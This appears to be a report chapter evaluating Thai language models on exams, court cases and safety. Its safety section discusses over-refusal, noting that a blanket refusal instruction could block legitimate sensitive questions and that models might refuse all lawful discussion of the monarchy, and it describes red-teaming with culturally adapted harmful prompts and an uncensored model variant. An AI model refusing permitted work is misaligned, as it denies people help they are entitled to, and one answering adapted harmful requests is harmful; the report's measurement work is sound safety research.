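Yuenyong and colleagues compared the 72-billion-parameter version of OpenThaiGPT 1.5, from 2024, with the Qwen2.5 model they had fine-tuned to make it. On the grade 9 Thai-language paper, OpenThaiGPT answered 21 of 25 questions correctly and Qwen2.5 answered 19. On the grade 12 paper, OpenThaiGPT got 37 of 65 right and Qwen2.5 got 39. Both models got 58 of 90 right across the two papers, so either exam alone could give the wrong impression.

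The full test had 1,169 questions, and there the Thai model was slightly ahead at every size:

| Size | Qwen2.5 | OpenThaiGPT 1.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 753 | 769 | 1.4 points |
| 14 billion | 830 | 836 | 0.5 points |
| 72 billion | 877 | 897 | 1.7 points |

Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but three in the same direction make a small real improvement more likely. The largest model also beat Qwen by 3 to 4 points on ThaiExam and M3Exam, two tests compiled by other teams. These gains are still modest for such a large training set.

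Later results for other models are similar. *SiamGPT* (2025) reports 63.0% on ThaiExam for SiamGPT-32B and 61.4% for Qwen3-32B, a difference of about nine questions on the full 565-question test. Single subjects still have very few questions; KBTG's grade 12 test in *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* had only 19 usable ones in mathematics.

### OpenThai 2.0 and Pathumma

The developers of OpenThai 2.0 tested four models themselves and published the results in iApp Technology's *OpenThai 2.0*. The main Thai test, OpenThaiEval, also comes from the OpenThaiGPT team. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai say it covers exam questions, sentence inference and regional knowledge.

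| Test | OpenThai 2.0 (27B) | Qwen3.8-27B | Typhoon 2.5 (30B) | Pathumma Think 3.0 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThaiEval | 84.2% | 82.0% | 74.2% | 66.0% |
| Following instructions in Thai | 79.5% | 77.2% | 74.9% | 49.8% |
| Mixing Thai and English naturally | 98.5% | 89.5% | 94.0% | 99.0% |
| General knowledge in English (MMLU-Redux) | 91.6% | 92.4% | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| Programming | 95.7% | 93.9% | 95.7% | 80.5% |

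OpenThai 2.0 beat the Qwen model it was built on by about two points on Thai exams and Thai instructions. Its lead was larger on mixing languages, where Pathumma did just as well. Pathumma scored lower elsewhere, but those scores are weak evidence about NECTEC's training because Pathumma is less than a third of OpenThai's size and the table has no Qwen model of Pathumma's size for comparison.

According to iApp Technology, these tests ran with written-out reasoning switched off. The company advises users to leave reasoning on for text, because switching it off cut the share of usable answers from 94% to 42% in its trial. If iApp ran Pathumma Think the same way, the model's 49.8% score for following instructions may be too low, since NECTEC trained it to reason before answering.

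The scores are also for version 2.0.0, from before the developers repaired the model's recall of facts about Thailand. They credit Panutat Tejasen's test, ThaiEval-2026, in their note on the repair. The same faulty version had scored higher than Qwen on the developers' own exam. Picking the right answer from a list is easier than recalling it, and a model can get better at one while getting worse at the other.

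The evidence for reading Thai documents is stronger. The measure is the character error rate, which is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text. OpenThai 2.0 cut the rate on handwriting from 0.649 to 0.261, and on books and Royal Gazette pages from 0.370 to 0.126. Gains this large on hundreds of samples are not due to chance, and they are consistent with the model's training, which was mostly on reading documents. However, the model is worse than Qwen at reading signs and other text in photographs, and SCB 10X's much smaller Typhoon-OCR 1.5 is far better at isolated handwriting, with an error rate of 0.054.

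NECTEC has published fewer comparisons for its newer models. *Pathumma llm vision 3.0.0 re* reports that NECTEC's latest document reader scores 0.496 on ThaiOCRBench, a test of reading and understanding Thai documents, against 0.442 for Typhoon-OCR 1.5. NECTEC gives no score for the Qwen model it started from. *Pathumma llm 4b 4.0.0* reports that a new 4-billion-parameter text model scores 85% on Thai versions of 500 mathematics problems, but gives no results for any other model. The new model's score for following Thai instructions ranges from 58.6% to 71.7%, depending on how strictly NECTEC marks the answers, so it is unclear how much the model improves on the 49.8% that iApp Technology measured for version 3.0.

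OpenThai now collects its evaluations in its *Thai AI Leaderboard*, which it describes as "a well-documented self-evaluation, not an independent audit". It warns readers not to compare scores from different tests.

### An outside test of the larger ThaiLLM model

In July 2026, AGIcafet tested ThaiLLM-30B while checking whether a compressed version worked as well as the original. It ran several other models for comparison:

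| Model | ThaiExam | Belebele-Thai | Bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThaiLLM-30B | 61.9% | 77.0% | 0.273 |
| ThaiLLM-30B, compressed | 61.4% | 76.6% | 0.286 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, compressed | 65.8% | 87.6% | 0.296 |
| Typhoon 2.5 30B | 60.4% | 85.6% | 0.480 |
| SEA-LION v4.5 27B | 61.9% | 84.3% | 0.591 |

Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. It is the training error L from the previous chapter in other units:

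bits per byte = −(1/B) · Σₜ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

B is the length of the text in bytes, and a Thai character normally takes three. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the comparison fair for models that split words into tokens differently. A model that gives high probability to each next token in the text gets a low score.

ThaiLLM-30B predicted Thai text best, but most of its lead over Qwen comes from an uneven comparison. AGIcafet ran Qwen only in compressed form, which makes predictions slightly worse. When ThaiLLM is compressed too, its lead shrinks from 0.023 to 0.010.

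ThaiLLM is also the only base model in the group. The others are assistants, and post-training a model to write replies usually makes it worse at continuing ordinary text, which favours ThaiLLM on bits per byte. The assistants probably have the advantage on exams, because they were trained to answer questions. Qwen leads by only about 22 questions out of 565 on ThaiExam, but by about 95 out of 900 on Belebele.

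ThaiLLM-30B came from the Qwen3-30B-A3B base model, not from Qwen3.6-27B, which is newer and uses far more parameters for each token. AGIcafet's results can help someone choose a model to download, but they can't show whether the Thai training helped. That would require testing the original base model under the same conditions.

Scores from different teams also aren't reliably comparable. AGIcafet's score for the 30-billion-parameter model on Belebele was 77.0%, below the 84.5% that the ThaiLLM project reported for its 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model's scores on XCOPA and XNLI were also lower, by about 20 points each. Different scoring methods are a much more likely explanation than the larger model being worse on all three tests.

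### Thai court cases

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models a much harder test. The researchers work at the Thai company VISAI AI and at VISTEC, a partner in ThaiLLM, but they did not make the Thai assistants they tested.

The test uses 500 cases from the Supreme Court, the Constitutional Court and the Supreme Administrative Court, spread evenly over 17 areas of law. A model receives the facts of a case and must give a verdict, the reasons for it and the sections of law that apply. The researchers keep the cases secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

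Every case has a date, because Thai law changes. In one 2014 case, a woman died without a husband, children or living parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court refused because the law did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model using today's law would get the case wrong. The researchers therefore give models the law as it stood on the day of the decision.

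Three AI models mark each answer from 0 to 10 under the Thai Bar Council's rules, and the median is the final score. An answer can earn at most 4 points if its verdict is wrong, and at most 1 if its verdict is right but its reasoning is useless.

Each model took the test three times: without reference material, with a tool for searching Thai law, and with a prompt that included the sections of law the court had relied on.

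| Model | Memory | Search | Law supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 3.18 | 5.48 | 6.04 |
| OpenThai 2.0 27B | 2.96 | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Typhoon-S 8B | 1.74 | 1.54 | 2.77 |
| Pathumma Think 8B | 1.71 | 1.46 | 2.70 |
| THaLLE 8B | 1.18 | 1.10 | 2.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.90 |
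| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 1.23 | 1.45 | 2.78 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal | 1.18 | 0.87 | 1.92 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest search score of all 33 models, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest among those with open weights. The AI judges come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which also made the seven highest-scoring models. The judges received the answers without model names, but they may still give higher scores to a familiar style. This possible bias matters less when comparing Thai models with Qwen.

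Pathumma and Typhoon-S beat Qwen3-8B by about half a point without search or the text of the law, and kept that lead with search. When the law was supplied, their leads shrank to 0.13 and 0.20 points, respectively. This suggests that they contain somewhat more knowledge of Thai law than Qwen but are hardly better at applying it. THaLLE was about level with Qwen, and OpenThaiGPT was behind in all three tests. All four assistants are built on ThaiLLM-8B, so the differences between them must come from what their developers did afterwards.

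Qwen3-8B, Pathumma and Typhoon-S all descend from Qwen3-8B-Base, so Akarajaradwong and colleagues call Qwen3-8B a sibling of the other two, not their parent. The test can't be run on ThaiLLM-8B itself because it is a base model. The comparison therefore sets the combined effect of Thai continued pretraining and post-training against that of Alibaba's post-training. THaLLE and OpenThaiGPT differ because their developers merged Qwen3-8B into them. OpenThaiGPT therefore did worse than one of the models used to make it.

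Access to search raised the scores of 27 of the 33 models and lowered those of Qwen3-8B, the four ThaiLLM assistants and OpenThai 2.0 Legal. Most of these six never searched, and Typhoon-S searched only 0.4 times per case. Pathumma searched 2.8 times per case and still lost 0.25 points. Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute this to Pathumma retrieving text it could not use, which only filled up its prompt. They did not test this separately, but it fits Pathumma's low score when it was given the right sections of the law.

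Searching seemed to keep Pathumma from inventing law. The researchers checked every citation against a database of Thai statutes and counted those that referred to a nonexistent law or section. With the search tool available, 2.0% of Pathumma's citations were invented, compared with 6.8% for Typhoon-S, 11.3% for THaLLE, 19.2% for Qwen3-8B and 23.8% for OpenThaiGPT. OpenThai 2.0 27B and the leading commercial models invented almost none. But only about a fifth of the sections Pathumma cited were among those the court had relied on, and it found about 14% of the court's sections.

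OpenThai 2.0 27B did far better than the 8-billion-parameter models, but it trailed its Qwen base model by 0.22 points without reference material, 0.38 with search and 0.19 with the law supplied. The researchers ran these two models only once per case, so the smaller gaps may be partly noise. Even so, the two-point gain the developers measured on Thai exams did not carry over to Thai law.

Most surprisingly, OpenThai 2.0 Legal, the specialist in Thai law, tied with OpenThaiGPT for last place with search. Its base, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, searched 2.9 times per case, while the legal version never searched. It also scored 0.86 points lower with the law supplied, so the failure to search was not its only problem. iApp Technology recommends the legal version over the general OpenThai 2.0 for legal work, but the general model scored nearly six times as high on this test with search.

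Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave every model the same prompt and used each one's default settings. They caution that a model trained for another style of prompt may do better than it did here. This could matter a lot for OpenThai 2.0 Legal, and perhaps for the assistants that never used the search tool. It is less likely to explain the low scores of the 8-billion-parameter models as a group, because none of them reached 3 points even when they were given the law and didn't have to search for it.

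The small models cost about a tenth of a cent per case, compared with US$1.16 for Claude Fable 5.1. But for an agency that must keep its files in Thailand, the realistic alternative is a larger open-weight model run on its own machines, such as Qwen3.8 27B. With search, Qwen scored 5.48, compared with 1.46 for Pathumma.

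## Safety measures and public use

Developers of Thai language models publish far less about safety than about exam scores. BDI, NECTEC and the OpenThai team do not appear to have published any test of how often their current models give harmful answers. The closest evidence comes from KBTG, which merged Qwen3-8B with ThaiLLM-8B. Without an added instruction to refuse harmful Thai prompts, the merged model refused only about a quarter of them.

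### What the developers disclose

A developer can filter harmful text out of the training data, train the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, or run a separate program that checks questions and answers. Tests with harmful prompts show how well these measures work.

| Model | Safety measure described | Harm test reported | Warnings to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThaiLLM-8B | None | None | Fine-tune it first and verify its output |
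| Pathumma Think 3.0.0 | None | None | None |
| Pathumma 4.0.0 | None | None | Tool calls may be wrong; not aimed at legal or clinical text |
| OpenThaiGPT on ThaiLLM | None | None | Answers may be inaccurate |
| OpenThai 2.0 | Thai-language guardrail | None | Not evaluated for medical or legal advice; needs human review |
| THaLLE | Optional instruction to refuse | Refusal rate | Add the instruction in consumer products |

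"None" means only that the published descriptions mention nothing. The OpenThaiGPT description, for example, is Featherless' summary of the developers' model card and may leave things out.

ThaiLLM-8B is a base model, so the teams that turn it into an assistant would normally add refusal training. Its model card strongly recommends fine-tuning but includes no advice about harmful answers. By contrast, SCB 10X's older base model, *llama 3 typhoon v1.5 8b*, carries a warning that it has no moderation mechanisms and may produce harmful or inappropriate responses.

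Featherless AI's *pathumma-thaillm-8b-think-3.0.0* (2026) describes two training stages for Pathumma Think 3.0.0 and does not mention safety in either. NECTEC's *Pathumma-llm-text-4.0.0* gives more detail about its newer 4-billion-parameter model. NECTEC fine-tuned this model on 7.1 million examples, about half of them instructions and most of the rest reasoning in English. It then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to write the better one. Other developers often use this method to teach refusals, but NECTEC used it on 6,303 pairs to improve formatting and style "rather than broad behavioural alignment". The training data is private, so outsiders can't check whether the instruction examples include any refusals.

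This matters more for Pathumma than for some of the other models, because NECTEC built it from a base model, which normally has no refusal training. KBTG and OpenThaiGPT both merged Qwen3-8B into their own models, and *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* notes that Alibaba gave Qwen3-8B safety training.

OpenThai 2.0 is the only model in the table with a named safety feature. On 31 August 2026, four days after announcing the model, iApp Technology released version 2.0.2 with "a Thai-language safety guardrail". The release note doesn't describe what the guardrail blocks or how it works. The company kept Qwen's standard chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each conversation, so it probably trained the guardrail into the model instead of adding hidden instructions. Version 2.0.2 also makes slightly more errors on printed documents, which suggests that the model's parameters changed.

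iApp reports no test of the guardrail with harmful prompts. It trained the model again the next day to improve factual recall, and its note on that version gives scores for facts, document reading, programming and following instructions, but not for safety. Further fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so the guardrail needed testing after that change too. Versions from before the guardrail are still available to download.

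On privacy, iApp and KBTG both stress that organisations can run the models on their own machines. This protects what users type, but it doesn't stop a model from repeating personal details from its training text.

### ThaiSafetyBench

The main public test of how models respond to harmful requests in Thai comes from Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues (2026), in *ThaiSafetyBench*. The researchers work for companies in the Siam Commercial Bank group, which also makes Typhoon. Their 1,954 prompts cover six risk areas:

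- discrimination and toxic language
- harmful relationships with chatbots, such as relying on one in a mental health crisis, and adult content
- leaks of private or confidential information
- malicious uses, such as fraud and disinformation campaigns
- misinformation
- Thai social and cultural harms, which include border disputes, damage to heritage, COVID-19, breaches of etiquette and the monarchy

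Translations from Do-Not-Answer, an English safety test, make up 48.1% of the prompts. The team wrote or generated another 32.7%, drawing on sources such as Thailand's Anti-Fake News Center and an official guide to manners. The remaining 19.2% come from data that SCB 10X had already used to make Typhoon 2 safer. Four of the 24 models tested were Typhoon 2 models, so they may have been trained on nearly a fifth of the test.

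GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each answer was harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of the two judges' results:

ASR = ½ · (H_GPT + H_Gemini) / N

N is the number of prompts, and each H is the number of answers one judge flagged as harmful, so a lower rate is better. If GPT-4.1 flagged 400 of 1,954 answers and Gemini flagged 300, the rate would be 17.9%.

Gemini was the more lenient judge for every model, but the two judges ranked the models in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.974), so the ranking is more dependable than the exact rates. The paper does not report checking the judges against Thai human graders, which would matter most for questions of etiquette and culture.

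Closed commercial models, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, generally had lower attack success rates than open models, but SeaLLMs-v3-7B, an open model for Southeast Asian languages, did about as well as the closed ones. Within a model family, the larger version was consistently safer. Models rarely leaked sensitive information and did worst on Thai social and cultural harms.

Ukarapol and colleagues compared models tuned for Thai or Southeast Asian languages with the general models they were built on, and found that some were safer and others less safe. They suggest that the effect depends on whether developers filtered harmful text and included safety examples. Because the study compared finished assistants, it can't separate the effect of continued pretraining from that of post-training.

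The test has no harmless prompts, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. It also uses only simple requests, and a model that refuses those may still comply with a more determined user.

### Does Thai context make models less safe?

Thai-specific prompts had a higher attack success rate than general ones in ThaiSafetyBench. But the two groups cover different subjects, which could explain the gap. Choi, Lim and Kim (2026), in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, made a closer comparison. They prepared two Thai versions of each of 500 English requests, one translated directly and the other adapted to Thai circumstances using local news, laws and online discussions. They then tested four open models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

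| Model | ASR, translated | ASR, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5% | 49.3% |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 58.9% | 68.2% |
| Average | 36.0% | 47.8% |

The average rise for Thai was 11.8 points, larger than for Korean, Japanese or Khmer. The Thai rise was largest for misinformation, at 20.3 points, and smallest for confidential information about organisations, at 3.3 points. Adapting a request can also make it more detailed or natural, so culture may not account for the whole difference.

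Gemma looked safest on the translated prompts, but Qwen was nearly seven points safer than Gemma on the adapted ones. A Thai agency that relied on a translated test could therefore choose the less safe model. None of the four models is Thai, though the OpenThaiGPT team fine-tuned this Qwen model to make the smallest version of OpenThaiGPT 1.5.

### Tests of OpenThaiGPT and ThaiLLM

Ukarapol and colleagues tested the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of OpenThaiGPT 1.5, but no Pathumma or ThaiLLM model. Developers can submit newer models by email to SCB DataX's *ThaiSafetyBench Leaderboard*. It is unclear whether NECTEC or BDI has done so.

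KBTG ran the test on its own models, using what was apparently an early copy of the full set of 1,954 prompts. It measured how often each model refused, with and without an instruction to turn down harmful requests:

| Model | No reasoning | No reasoning, told to refuse | Reasoning | Reasoning, told to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.6% | 85.3% | 19.7% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-8B + ThaiLLM-8B | 26.8% | 92.4% | 27.4% | 75.3% |
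| THaLLE (three-way merge) | 30.0% | 94.7% | 25.4% | 79.4% |

KBTG reported a refusal rate of 26.8% but did not measure how many of the other answers were harmful. A model that corrects a false rumour, for example, has not refused, but it has done no harm. The remaining 73.2% is therefore not an attack success rate, and KBTG's results can't be compared directly with those of Ukarapol and colleagues.

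In KBTG's results, the two-model merge of Qwen and ThaiLLM refused 7.8 percentage points less often than Qwen without reasoning, a difference of about 150 prompts, but 7.7 points more often with reasoning. These results give no clear evidence that the Thai base model makes an assistant less willing to refuse. All three models refused too little by default.

The instruction made a much bigger difference than the choice of model. KBTG writes that the improvement did not appear in reasoning mode, but in its own results the two-model merge rose from 27.4% to 75.3% with the instruction in that mode. The merged models did lose their lead over Qwen when reasoning was on. KBTG attributes the weaker result to the fact that it did no safety training for reasoning, and recommends adding the instruction in any consumer product.

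KBTG's instruction may make the model less useful, because it requires the model to refuse sensitive and ambiguous requests as well as harmful ones, without offering an explanation or alternative. Banks and hospitals get many sensitive questions from people with good reasons to ask them. KBTG tested the instruction only on harmful prompts, so the tests don't show how many ordinary questions it would block.

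### Filters for Thai answers

Developers can add a separate safety filter without retraining the assistant. SCB 10X released one for Thai, Typhoon2-Safety, with its Typhoon 2 models in December 2024. Ukarapol and colleagues have since released ThaiSafetyClassifier, a small model that labels answers as safe or harmful. They made it mainly as a cheap substitute for the AI judges.

The classifier was 84.4% accurate, but 79.5% of answers in the full dataset were safe, so a program that labelled every answer safe would do nearly as well. The researchers report averages across both classes, which don't show how many harmful answers the classifier misses. It also reads at most 256 tokens of the prompt and answer combined, so it can miss harmful material late in a long reply.

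The classifier's data contains 46,893 prompt-answer pairs, almost exactly 24 times the 1,954 prompts in ThaiSafetyBench, so it probably consists of the 24 models' answers to that benchmark. If so, GPT-4.1 labelled about a fifth of all the answers harmful, and the classifier's accuracy on other kinds of questions is unknown.

### The missing monarchy prompts

The public version of ThaiSafetyBench has 1,889 prompts. Ukarapol and colleagues removed another 65 about the monarchy to comply with what they call "Thai regulations". They don't name a law, but insulting the king, queen, heir or regent is a crime in Thailand, punishable by up to 15 years in prison for each offence. According to CIVICUS Monitor's *Thailand* (2026), the authorities have charged or convicted scores of people over speeches and social media posts. Publishing prompts designed to produce insults to the monarchy could put the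 researchers at risk.

The omission can change a model's overall attack success rate by only about three points. It matters more to a Thai agency that wants to know whether its chatbot might write something that could lead to prosecution, because the agency can't find this out from the public test.

Even the full set does not measure whether a model refuses too much. The researchers define this harm as content that "risks offending or destabilizing reverence for the monarchy", which is much broader than a threat or a false accusation. A model could do well by refusing to discuss the monarchy at all, including its history and constitutional role. Detecting this would require ordinary, lawful questions about the monarchy.

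### Safeguards and open weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Featherless AI's *openthaigpt-thaillm-8b-instruct-v0.7.2-research-preview-light-uncen* (2026) describes an OpenThaiGPT model modified in this way. The developers argue that openness lets others build on the models, and KBTG adds that banks can adapt them and run them privately.

For the current small models, the case for openness seems stronger. Anyone who wants to misuse a model of this size can already use Qwen3-8B, which writes Thai, so keeping ThaiLLM closed would do little to stop them. It would also prevent outside researchers from testing the model on their own machines. An agency can put its own filter around an open model, and changes that other people make to their copies don't affect the agency's copy. This argument would weaken if Thai developers released a model with dangerous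 abilities that other open models lacked.

### The trial at Siriraj Hospital

Developers can use ThaiLLM through a public programming interface, and iApp offers OpenThai 2.0 free on a website. Use by public institutions is at an earlier stage. In September 2026, BDI's acting head of research said that Siriraj, a large public teaching hospital in Bangkok, was testing ThaiLLM to help screen patients and initially assess their risk.

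According to Post Today's report of his remarks, doctors check the model's work closely and patient data stays in Thailand. He also said the work demands high accuracy and strict safety standards, but the report does not include the standards or any results. It also omits the version of ThaiLLM and the number of patients involved.

The most dangerous mistake in screening is to rate an urgent case as low risk. Doctors can catch it if they assess every patient themselves, but not if they review only the patients the model flags. The published account does not make clear which happens at Siriraj. ThaiSafetyBench would not help much in assessing this risk, since a model can refuse every harmful request and still misjudge a patient's symptoms.

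### The plan for government chatbots

Post Today's *ปลดล็อกบริการรัฐ! Pathumma LLM สู่ AI Agent เชื่อมโยงทุกหน่วยงาน* (2026) reported on 6 August that NECTEC plans to make Pathumma a central agent platform linking the AI systems of different agencies. An agent can use other software to carry out a task in several steps, so a citizen could in principle deal with several agencies in one conversation.

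Several agencies already have chatbots of their own:

- The Ministry of Justice has one that explains more than 168 laws in everyday Thai.
- The Revenue Department has assistants for tax questions.
- The Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Lands each have one for their own subjects.
- The Department of Provincial Administration has one that answers questions about public services and connects to a database to track citizens' complaints.

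Post Today does not report that any of them runs on Pathumma. The central platform is still a plan, and Post Today gives no date for connecting them.

Linking the chatbots would create risks that a question-and-answer service doesn't have. NECTEC warns that Pathumma 4.0.0 may produce malformed or invented tool calls when a tool's description is incomplete or ambiguous. An agent connected to government databases could look up the wrong person's complaint or send a request to the wrong office. Legal questions are another weak point. In the court-case test, most of the sections of law that Pathumma Think cited were not the ones the court had used.

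Post Today's account of the plan mentions no safeguards. It doesn't cover which records the platform could read, whether it could change them, or when an official would have to approve an action.
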